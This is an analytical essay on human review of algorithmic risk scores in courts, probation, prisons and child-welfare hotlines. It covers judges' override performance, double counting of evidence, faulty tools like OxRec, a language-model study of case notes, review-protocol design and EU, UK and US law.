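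Judges in Virginia systematically overrode risk scores to be lenient with young defendants. This pattern had little to do with faulty scores, since young defendants scored high because young people reoffend more. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' likelihood of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Some of the young people who received leniency probably reoffended, and a study that counted failed predictions would count those overrides as mistakes. But courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame.

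Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study by Angelova and colleagues (2025) in which some judges who overrode a pretrial tool made better decisions than the tool recommended, while others made worse ones.

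## Information that people have and the data lack

The main difference between judges who override a score well and those who do it badly seems to be how they use facts that the score leaves out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons for letting people override an algorithm: the data may contain errors, or the case may have unusual features. A reviewer needs contextual information to act on either reason. Details of the case, such as a caller's description of an injury, can show that one child differs from others with the same score, while details of the tool, such as whom the training data covered, can show that the scores are inaccurate for a whole group.

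### When a fact about the case helps

A fact about the case improves on the score if it helps to predict the outcome, if the score doesn't already reflect it, and if the reviewer gives it roughly the right weight. Bayes' rule shows what the right weight is:

odds with the fact = odds from the score × (a ÷ b)

Here a is the share of people for whom the fact is true among those with this score who later have the outcome, and b is the same share among those with this score who do not.

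Suppose a defendant's score gives him a 20 percent chance of missing a hearing, or odds of 1 to 4, and his lawyer tells the judge that he has just lost his job. If 30 percent of the people with his score who miss a hearing have recently lost a job, compared with 15 percent of those who attend, the ratio of the two rates is 2. His odds double to 2 to 4, a 33 percent chance. If the two rates are equal, the judge should not change the estimate. In practice, she has to guess the ratio from the cases she remembers.

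A judge can badly misjudge a defendant's risk if she counts a fact that the score already includes. Suppose 10 percent of a court's defendants miss a hearing (odds of 1 to 9), and an earlier missed hearing triples the odds. A tool that uses this fact gives a defendant with an earlier missed hearing odds of 3 to 9, or 25 percent. The judge sees the 25 percent, finds the missed hearing in his file and triples the odds again. Her estimate is now 50 percent, twice what it should be.

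Double counting can also happen with a fact that isn't one of the tool's inputs. Suppose the tool ignores homelessness, which is twice as common among defendants who miss hearings as among those who attend. Many homeless defendants have missed earlier hearings, and the tool does count those. Among people with the same score, homelessness might be only 1.2 times as common among those who miss hearings. A homeless man with a score of 25 percent then has a risk of about 29 percent, but a judge who doubled his odds would put it at 40 percent.

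It is sometimes right to adjust a score for a known fact. When Allegheny's software wrongly read a family's history as zero, a screener who raised her estimate because of earlier removals was adding information the score lacked. If the score had been correct, she would have been counting the removals twice. To tell which was happening, she would have needed to see the values the software used.

### Judging the overrides of 62 judges

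In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how well bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city used information beyond the score. Their data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The law directed the judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of a missed hearing or a new arrest.

For each case, the judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and all the tool's inputs. It also contained facts the tool didn't use, including a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and whether he had a telephone. In about 10 percent of cases, a pretrial services officer had noted an aggravating factor, usually that the defendant seemed to threaten the community. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The extra information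 was therefore mostly on paper, and the study provides little evidence about what a judge can learn from meeting a defendant.

The judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of those to release. A judge might override the tool because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss a hearing or get arrested. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, her choice of whom to release was worse than the tool's. The comparison in Dane County was harder to interpret because the judges there released more people than the tool recommended.

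The judge would have detained some of those 80 people, so the data don't show how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did. For each judge, they plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

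By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the journal version. On average, the misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing people at random. That result is less secure because it depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have missed a hearing or been arrested if the court had released everyone. Among the 83 percent the court did release, the rate was 15.9 percent, so the estimate implies a rate of only about 9 percent for the people it detained. It would be surprising if judges had detained people who posed less risk than those they released. If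 the true rate for all defendants were 16.7 percent, two standard errors above the estimate, the rate for detained people would be about 21 percent.

The comparison with the tool is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the most favourable assumption about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. The result was similar when they counted only arrests for violent crimes. But a new arrest is only a proxy for a new crime. If a judge detained a man because she rightly expected him to commit a crime that the police would never solve, the comparison does not count her decision as correct.

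A judge's performance in the first half of her cases helped to predict her performance in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck. More experienced judges did no better, and neither did judges who overrode the tool less often. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

### What the better judges did differently

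Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a better and a weaker group, although the estimates for individual judges were imprecise. They put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the tool was below 90 percent, so some judges in that group may have done worse than the tool. Overall, the misconduct rate under the better group was 1.5 points lower than under the tool, and the rate under the weaker group was 3.5 points higher.

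Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was on probation or parole than another defendant with the same detailed risk score. This looks like double counting, because the tool had already counted probation and parole. Some extra weight might be justified, though, because the tool's simple points system may give probation too few points. The judges' use of recorded facts accounted for only about 0.7 points of the weaker group's 3.5-point shortfall.

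The groups differed more in how they used facts outside the score. Weaker judges were less likely than better judges to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people with an aggravating factor or a charge of violence against an adult, although both facts did predict misconduct.

Judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, her release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over her next four shifts. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. They also fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and not at all among the better ones, but chance could plausibly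 explain the difference between the two groups of judges.

Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about how they decide whether to set money bail. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race. The sample is small, and Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive.

The better judges' results may be partly due to the release conditions they set, not only to better predictions. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, the better judges would have had better results even if their predictions were no better. Knowing that a defendant is addicted can help a judge choose a condition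 of release, whether or not it helps her predict what he would do without one.

Research in other professions is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees. In another, algorithmic predictions improved radiologists' accuracy on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

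### The current charge

Judges can also misuse information that the tool has too. The bail judges studied by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the current charge too much weight. Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, calls this "Current Offense Bias" and thinks it largely explains why an algorithm predicted flight risk much better than the judges did. He compares it to availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

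A risk score may already account for the general seriousness of a charge but not for a detail in its description. In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges apparently paid too little attention to one detail of the charge, the alleged violence against an adult. Simply telling judges to pay less attention to the charge could therefore keep them from giving its seriousness too much weight, but it could also lead them to neglect details that the score lacks.

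### Overrides and racial disparities

Case context can also change who benefits when a judge overrides the tool. Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants with the same estimated potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the tool would have produced, and more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps. The measure of misconduct includes arrests, though, so racial differences in policing could distort the result. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' uneven overrides increased racial disparities in pretrial release, according to *Ghosting the Machine*.

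### Facts about the tool

American courts have allowed risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges will decide how much to rely on them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes two such rulings. In *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), Indiana's supreme court trusted trial judges to give the tools "proper consideration and appropriate weight". In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court acknowledged that COMPAS was imperfect and said judges should use discretion when assessing a defendant's score.

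A judge can't give a risk score the appropriate weight unless she knows something about how it works and how often it is right. *Ghosting the Machine* cites research showing that judges in Virginia differed widely in how well they understood risk assessment.

Some facts about a tool are much more useful than others. A screener who knows that the tool was trained to predict placement in care won't mistake the score for the chance of an injury, but she still doesn't know whether that chance is higher or lower than the score. A judge who knows that the training data contained nobody under 25 has a reason to set aside a 19-year-old's score. If she learns that a tool is ten years old, she can do little with that unless she also knows how much reoffending has changed since then. The share of flagged people who went on to reoffend gives her a starting point for estimating a flagged defendant's risk,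 while overall accuracy doesn't, as the RisCanvi example showed.

A general warning can make decisions worse. Suppose a judge disagrees with 100 scores, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Defendants under 25 account for 10 of the right scores and 20 of the wrong ones. Without a warning, she follows half of the scores, whether they are right or wrong, and decides 50 cases correctly. With a general notice to be cautious, she follows only 30 percent of the scores, right or wrong, and decides 42 cases correctly. With a notice that the tool has no data on people under 25, she rejects all of their scores, follows half of the others, and decides 55 cases correctly.

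| | Right scores rejected | Wrong scores followed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| General warning | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| Warning about defendants under 25 | 40 | 5 | 45 |

The general warning reduces the number of wrong scores she follows, so it would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. But of the scores it leads her to reject, more are right than wrong. The specific warning does better because it helps her tell right scores from wrong ones. With other numbers, the general warning could do more good than harm, for example if most of the scores she disagreed with were wrong.

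Judges and study participants don't always use what they know about a tool. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were trained in the scoring system and had a full list of its factors, but they still gave probation and parole a lot of extra weight. Because all of them were trained, nobody can tell whether they would have done worse without the training. Participants in the Pennsylvania experiment saw evidence that their model was well calibrated, but they would have predicted better by following it.

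### Language models that read case notes

Angelova and colleagues suggest that developers could make algorithms more accurate by adding the facts that the best judges use. In child welfare, many such facts are in caseworkers' written notes, which ordinary risk tools can't use. A language model might be able to extract those facts.

Moon and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system for so long. They tried to use a model to track families' progress on their service plans, rather than to score risk. A plan lists activities, such as learning better ways to control anger, and caseworkers then write notes on every visit, call and message. The 720 families in the data had an average of 73 notes each.

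The researchers used Llama 3.1, a small model that can run on a local computer, so the notes never had to leave the agency's control. The model summarised each note and then answered yes or no to whether the summary showed work or progress on a planned activity. One researcher labelled all 6,031 notes from 100 of the cases by hand, with help from two agency staff on the unclear ones.

| Length of case | Agreement with human labels | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
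|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model found most of the relevant notes but also marked many irrelevant ones as relevant, especially in longer cases. These figures imply that about 21 percent of its "yes" answers were wrong in the shortest cases and about 35 percent in the longest. A supervisor who relied on those answers could think a family was working on its plan when it wasn't. She would also get the least reliable help with long, complicated files, the ones she would most like to avoid reading in full.

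Some of the mistakes came from vague wording. If a plan called for the family to strengthen its "support system", the model tended to accept any note about support. Other mistakes occurred because the researchers had removed people's names for privacy. When a plan required a particular parent to do something, the model gave credit if anyone did it, whereas the human reader could usually work out from pronouns and other details which parent a note was about. The model also missed relevant notes because it didn't recognise a hospital's initials or the name of a mental-health form.

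A larger model, or one with a glossary of local terms, might avoid some of these errors, but people would still disagree about what counts as progress. In one case, the plan called for the parents to work with a family mediator, but they were in such conflict that the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. The agency staff saw reasons both for and against counting this as work on the plan. The human labels are therefore an imperfect standard, and some of the model's apparent errors were judgment calls.

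The plans also went out of date. A plan's goal might be for a parent to communicate better with a child, and then a court would put the parent under house arrest, which made visits impossible. In the longest cases, the notes increasingly covered new problems that weren't in the plan, such as drug use or criminal charges. A model that measured progress against the old plan could miss the most important development in the case.

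Language models may be more useful for pointing staff to such changes. Moon and colleagues also had the model sort notes by theme, such as health, custody or conflict at home. The themes, combined with the human labels, showed when caseworkers had started addressing matters outside the plan. That could prompt a supervisor to read the recent notes and revise the plan. But the researchers only spot-checked the theme labels, and they didn't test whether caseworkers made better decisions with the model's help.

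If an agency fed a model's summaries of case notes into a risk tool, screeners would have a new reason to check the original notes. Suppose a summary says that a father attended an anger-management course, but the mother's brother was the one who attended. The risk score would be too low, and a screener who read only the summary would see the course as a good reason to agree with the score. If the summary were correct, the score would already account for the course, and a screener who lowered her estimate further because of it would be counting it twice.

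## Designing human review of scores

A screener can catch a summary that mistakes an uncle for the father only if she can open the original notes and has time to read them. Her agency controls both, and it also decides whether and when she sees a score and what she has to write down. Each of these choices helps with some faults in the data but not others.

### Whether to show the score

Hiding scores stops people from following wrong ones, whatever the fault in the data, but it also deprives them of the correct ones. Dane County would probably have lost little by hiding the PSA, since showing it to judges made no detectable difference to their mistakes. Allegheny County might have lost more by hiding its scores, because staff investigated more of the high-risk reports after the county introduced the tool.

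An agency could also hide only the doubtful scores. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of handling them. With selective abstention, the software withholds an uncertain prediction and the judge decides without it. With selective friction, the judge sees the prediction with a yellow flag beside it. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a predicted risk p is

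H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the risk is 0 or 100 percent, and 1 when it is 50 percent. If an agency sets the threshold at 0.9, the software will withhold or flag every risk between about 32 and 68 percent.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction, which flags an uncertain prediction, to abstention, which withholds it, mainly on legal grounds. Models tend to be less certain about groups with little training data, so abstention could mean that judges decide without a prediction more often for women and members of ethnic minorities. Under Britain's Equality Act, an agency would have to justify abstention as a proportionate way to reduce mistakes, which is difficult when it could flag the predictions instead.

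Flagging a prediction can also do harm. The researchers worry most about a judge who sees a flagged low-risk prediction, disregards it and gives a harsh sentence. They have no data on how often this would happen, and they leave open whether friction improves decisions. They also cite Angelova and colleagues as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random, but that study was about bail judges.

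Entropy is a poor warning of many data faults because it depends only on how close a prediction is to even odds, not on whether the training data included similar people. If a model trained only on people over 25 gives a 19-year-old a 10 percent risk, the entropy is 0.47, which is too low to trigger a flag. A well-founded prediction of 50 percent always triggers one.

### A first judgment and the records

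People who record their own judgment before seeing a score could be less likely to follow a wrong score that looks believable, as OxRec's did. The experiments on this have produced conflicting results. A stronger reason to record judgments first is that the agency can later check what people thought before they saw the score. Inspectie JenV had no such record when it examined OxRec.

Recording an estimate before seeing the score takes about a minute per case, and some people will stick to a bad first estimate. Others may open the score first and enter an estimate to match, so the software should hide the score until it has saved the estimate.

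The quality of a first judgment depends on the records behind it, so staff need the original files. They also need to see what the software used, as Allegheny's false zeros showed. Dutch probation officers can already see some of this. They can't see the weights in OxRec, but in three other tools they use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences (STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007), they can see how many points each answer added.

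The screen should list the score's inputs only after the screener has recorded her first judgment, so that she doesn't read the list instead of the file.

### Missing, expired and unusual inputs

In Allegheny, a zero could mean that a family had no earlier reports or that a database query had failed. If the software had detected the failure and displayed "no answer", screeners would have known to check. A notice on OxRec's screen could likewise have warned officers that the model treated everyone as free of severe mental illness.

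Scores also expire. Catalan prison staff should repeat the RisCanvi assessment every six months, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* found longer gaps between assessments in most prisoners' records. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had either never done one or let it lapse.

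The 79 percent figure suggests that the screen should show the date of every score and mark those older than six months. It doesn't show that missing assessments led to violence, because nonviolent prisoners may have lacked valid assessments just as often.

People pay less attention to a flag the more often it appears, which clinicians call alert fatigue. An agency should therefore flag only problems that staff can act on, and each flag should name the problem, such as a lack of data on people under 25.

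### Percentages and categories

Showing a percentage helps when staff would otherwise guess what "high risk" means. In the Dutch service, STATIC-99R's "high" category starts at a 19.6 percent chance of reoffending, while OxRec's starts at 50 percent for any new offence. A 25 percent risk would therefore count as high on STATIC-99R and low on OxRec. For the three sexual-offence tools, officers see only the category, and Inspectie JenV warns that they could misread it.

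Staff may ignore a percentage even when it is displayed. In Douglas County, the screen showed percentages, but the teams discussed only the score from 1 to 20. A percentage can also make a miscalibrated score look more precise than it is. A better display would add local outcomes, for example "of the last 200 people here with this score, 24 reoffended within two years". The agency would have to track people's outcomes to report this.

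### Reasons and second opinions

Dutch officers must give reasons for departing from OxRec's result but not for adopting it. Sargeant and colleagues suggest that agencies record why people agree as well as why they disagree. They think this is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, though nobody has established which kind of record improves decisions.

Having officers write down why they agree with OxRec need not take much time. They agreed with it about 34,000 times a year, so at three minutes each, writing the reasons would take about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one full-time job for the whole service. The greater risk is that officers would paste in a stock phrase. Asking for one fact that the tool doesn't use would make that harder, and would also discourage officers from double counting facts already in the score.

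A second reviewer is most useful when she forms her own view before seeing the score or her colleague's decision. If each reviewer independently catches half of the wrong scores, together they catch three-quarters. But if both rely on the same false record, the second reviewer may not catch any errors that the first missed.

With RisCanvi, prison professionals enter the data, and a separate group of validators checks whether the resulting risk level fits and can change it. But an official named Camps said that the validators' decisions matched the algorithm's risk levels in at least 95 percent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

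The validators may have agreed with most of those results anyway, but such a high rate still limits how many errors they could have corrected. Among people released in 2019, RisCanvi missed 84 percent of those who later returned to prison. If validators had changed 5 percent of all the results, and each change had corrected a miss, they would still have missed about two-thirds of the people who returned. This calculation is rough because Camps's figure is an estimate and the tool also predicts other outcomes.

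Carlos Castillo, who co-wrote the study of the 2019 releases, views the tool more favourably. In *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, a profile by his research institution, ICREA, he describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If he is right, more overrides would not necessarily help prisoners, because staff might raise more risk levels than they lowered.

Staff who lower a risk level may also worry about how others will use the original level. If it stays in the file, a prosecutor who opposes parole could cite it against the prisoner. But deleting it would make later audits impossible, so the agency should keep it and put the reason for the change directly beside it.

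### Learning how cases turned out

Of the steps here, only feedback on outcomes could show staff that a tool is miscalibrated or that the population has changed. The feedback has to cover groups of cases, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a score was accurate. An agency could send each team a yearly table comparing predicted and observed outcome rates for each range of scores.

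Such a table arrives at least two years late for OxRec and five years late for RisCanvi. It also repeats any fault in the label, such as the missing arrests in Memphis.

### Checks that a reviewer can't replace

None of these steps could have shown a probation officer that OxRec's formulas were the wrong way round. The service could have found the error in 2018 by using the published formula to work out one score by hand, for a man detained for a year, and comparing it with OxRec's score. It needs to rerun such tests after every change, including repairs, because fixing one error can expose another.

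Recomputing scores catches software errors but doesn't show whether the model suits the local population. To check that, an agency has to validate the tool on local data. OxRec's developer tested it before the Dutch launch and found an AUC of 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The predicted risks were also too high, so the developer lowered them for everyone in the same way.

The service changed the definitions of 11 of the tool's 13 inputs. In the Swedish data, a person counted as employed if he had at least four hours of paid work a month. In the Netherlands, volunteering and caring for one's children also count. The original weights stayed in place, and nobody has validated the tool periodically since.

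Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) describes a table that gives the maximum risk to any prisoner from outside the EU who has no ties to Spain, even if he has the lowest score on everything else. The table also counts a lack of earlier temporary releases against him, so one refusal makes the next more likely. A prison lawyer can object to this in each case, but only a study of many releases could show whether the table's points still match the risk.

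Someone also has to audit the labels. In Catalonia, a man who returns to prison for a crime he committed before his first sentence doesn't count as having reoffended. The Catalan study used a program to apply the legal rules. Justice department researchers then checked random samples, explained the mistakes and repeated the process until the program's labels matched their own. This makes the labels consistent and easier to update, but it doesn't settle whether a return to prison is the right outcome to predict.

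Auditing a tool's inputs can be just as important. OxRec uses a neighbourhood score and income, which the Dutch human rights institute considers likely proxies for race or nationality. The probation service replied that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. This is a weak defence, because such a small effect also suggests that the tool would lose little accuracy without the score. The service never tested the tool without the two inputs.

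### Patterns that nobody collects

An agency can involve a person in every decision and still miss a recurring fault. In one Dutch city, caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare with the help of Avola, software that turns the law into a series of rules. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations to map who supervises and informs whom, then trace how an error could get past the safeguards.

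In one scenario, a database holds out-of-date information about an applicant. The caseworker misses this because she thinks the software simply applies the law, and the applicant loses benefits he is entitled to. His complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for his file. If the municipality handles every complaint separately, nobody sees that twenty other people have the same problem or asks the developer to fix it.

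These failures are possible, but the researchers did not observe them. Avola also applies rules instead of predicting behaviour, so a correct answer exists when the decision is made. Still, the city's documents make the failures plausible. The city's impact assessment dismissed errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". One participant also noted that quality-assurance staff check whether departures from Avola are justified, which could discourage caseworkers from disagreeing with it.

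An agency that uses risk scores should count overrides and complaints together, by office, type of case and whether the score was thought too high or too low. A sudden rise in overrides of low scores might be the first sign of a database fault. A fall to almost no overrides might mean that staff have stopped reading the files.

Human review also needs a rule for switching the tool off, to avoid delays like OxRec's. That tool was not paused until seven months after the first warning, and no single person or body in the probation service was responsible for its algorithms. A written rule could name someone with the authority to stop the tool and specify in advance what would require a stop, such as any test case that the tool puts in the wrong category. Staff would also have to practise working without the score, which takes time away from cases.

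### A call to the hotline

Suppose a neighbour reports that a four-year-old is often alone in the evening. A county could ask its screener to work as follows:

1. She reads the family's file and records whether she would send an investigator and how likely she thinks a placement is. The county needs this record to measure deference, which De-Arteaga and colleagues had to infer from the final decisions.
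2. The software shows the score, the percentage and the main inputs. If it lists no earlier reports and she has just read four, she has caught one of Allegheny's false zeros.
3. The screen gives the four-year-old's score separately from the household's highest. This deals with the American Civil Liberties Union's example, in which a teenager's score put a whole family under the high-risk protocol.
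4. If her judgment and the score are far apart, or if one alarming record explains both, she checks a fact outside the database. A call to the father could reveal that a stranger's conviction is in his file.
5. She writes one sentence of reasons, whatever she decides. A supervisor reads a random sample and all the large disagreements, including those where she closed a report with a low score that she had first wanted to investigate. Allegheny's approval rule covered only high scores.

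If this review adds five minutes to each of 80 decisions a day, it would take nearly seven hours of staff time daily, or about one extra screener. It would not show that placement is a poor measure of danger. To test that, the county's analysts would have to compare placement with other outcomes, such as hospital treatment for injuries. They would also have to recompute a sample of scores every night to find faulty queries.

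### A probation report

An officer preparing a report for court has more time than a screener, but the errors may be too small for her to notice, so the service has to do more of the work.

| Step | Past failure it could have caught |
|---|---|
| Before launch and after each update, analysts run test cases against the published formula | The swapped formulas and the wrong weight for drug misuse |
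| The officer records a percentage before OxRec opens | None directly, but it would show how far officers moved towards wrong scores |
| The screen lists what the model leaves out | Estimates that were too low for people with psychosis |
| The screen shows how close the percentage is to a cut-off | A "low" that a small error had turned from "medium" |
| The officer gives reasons for agreeing or disagreeing | Adoption of the score because it needed less justification |
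| The file keeps both estimates and the software version | The ministry's inability to reconstruct officers' judgments |
| Each year, analysts compare predicted and actual reoffending for detained and non-detained people | Years of estimates that were too low for one group and too high for the other |

Only the first and last rows would have pointed directly to the faulty formulas. The others would have limited the damage or made it measurable.

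### Effects of years of use

A protocol that works in its first month may not work after three years, when staff have grown used to the score. Most trials of algorithmic assistance can't detect this change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure to the algorithm (*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*).

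They propose measuring four effects. Suppose a hotline compares four groups of screeners after a year (the numbers are invented):

| Screeners' experience | Mistakes per 100 reports |
|---|---|
| Never had a score | 20 |
| See a score for the first time | 16 |
| Have had scores all year | 19 |
| Had scores all year and have just lost them | 23 |

The immediate effect here is four fewer mistakes (16 instead of 20). The habituation effect is three more (19 instead of 16), perhaps because screeners have stopped checking. The global effect is the sum of these two, one fewer mistake (19 instead of 20). The skilling effect, which compares people who have lost the score with people who never had it, is three more mistakes (23 instead of 20).

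A trial that showed the same screeners a score on some reports and not on others could greatly overstate the tool's benefit if their unaided judgment had declined since the tool was introduced. Suppose they made 20 mistakes before the tool was introduced, and now make 19 with the score and 23 without it. The trial would suggest that the tool prevented four mistakes, when its introduction had prevented only one. Dane County's trial randomised cases in this way. Imai and colleagues found no evidence that earlier cases had influenced later ones, but they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

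Wang and Baiocchi's solution is a "stepped double wedge" design. Some workers always have the score and some never do. Others start using it on different dates, and a fourth group stops on different dates. The late starters show the score's immediate effect, and the workers who stop show any loss of skill.

The design needs many workers, because each one supplies only one history. A hotline with 30 screeners would have seven or eight in each group. The design also assumes that one worker's exposure doesn't affect another's decisions, which is doubtful in an office where screeners discuss cases. And the agency must leave the tool unchanged throughout the study, which would be wrong if someone discovered a serious fault.

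### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Agencies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

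These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month. For AI built into regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028. Tools that public authorities already use may have longer to comply. Before the Omnibus, Inspectie JenV put OxRec's deadline at 2 August 2030.

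The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's risk of offending for law enforcement, but not child-welfare screening. The closest entry covers eligibility for essential public benefits and services, which is a poor fit for an investigation the family didn't request. The list also includes tools that police use to predict who will become a victim of crime, so the Act might cover a child's score when police use it but not when a child-welfare hotline uses the same score.

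It is also unclear which tools count as AI under the EU AI Act. The Dutch probation service argued that OxRec doesn't, because it does not keep learning while in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, reject that argument because the Act says only that an AI system *may* adapt after deployment. In their view, the harder question is whether a tool can infer how to produce an output, which is another part of the definition.

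Inspectie JenV thinks OxRec meets that requirement because its developers trained it on the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. One reason to doubt this is that people chose OxRec's variables and structure beforehand, and used the data only to set the weights, which many would call ordinary statistics. But Bijlsma and colleagues point out that computer scientists call naive Bayes, a common method in spam filters, machine learning, even though it also only estimates weights within a fixed structure. Bijlsma and colleagues consider Inspectie JenV's view plausible but not settled.

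The inspectorate decided that the three sexual-offence tools are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. Officers agreed with those tools in 82.1 percent of cases, slightly more often than with OxRec. A legal duty that depends on how developers arrived at the scoring rules could therefore exclude the tools that staff follow most.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a public agency can't avoid the restriction just by having an employee sign off on each score. But the ruling concerned credit, and police and prisons often fall under a separate EU directive with a similar restriction.

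Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as the right to contest them. These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Sargeant and colleagues warn that this gives agencies an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little.

The United States has no general federal law on how state courts or county hotlines should review scores. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office calls for human oversight of high-impact AI, but only in federal agencies. Some states regulate the tools themselves. A 2019 California law requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk tools at least every three years, and an Idaho law passed the same year opens the data and documents behind pretrial tools to public inspection. In Wisconsin, judges receive the warnings required by *Loomis* but must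 decide for themselves how to account for a tool's faults.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. His argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments often permit a risky algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it.
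2. People can't reliably provide the oversight that these policies expect.
3. The promise of oversight still reassures officials and the public, so agencies can adopt faulty tools without defending them properly, and frontline staff take the blame when something goes wrong.
4. Governments should therefore stop accepting human oversight as a sufficient reason to permit an algorithm.

The AI Act bans tools that predict a person's crimes from profiling alone. Inspectie JenV concluded that OxRec falls outside the ban because an officer makes the final estimate.

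Green's second premise is too broad, because Allegheny screeners did compensate for many false zeros, whether or not they recognised them. But the argument still holds if staff can catch only some kinds of fault, since policies promise a general safeguard. OxRec's formulas and Memphis's arrest figures are good evidence for that weaker claim.

The third premise is the hardest to test, since nobody knows which tools agencies would have rejected without the promise of human review. OxRec is consistent with it, because the probation service stressed that its staff made the final decision while nobody checked the code. But oversight rules can also expose a faulty tool. Inspectie JenV judged the service partly against guidance on meaningful human intervention, which gave it more grounds to criticise the training and the order of the screens.

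Green instead proposes requiring an agency to show, before it uses a tool, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would also have a say in whether to approve the tool. These requirements would have forced the Dutch service to test its software and its officers' use of it before 2018. But a small county might never have enough cases to prove that its screeners catch wrong scores, and would then have to pool its data with others or do without the tool. Unaided screeners make mistakes too, so doing without the tool isn't automatically safer, and a fair test would have to measure those mistakes as well.
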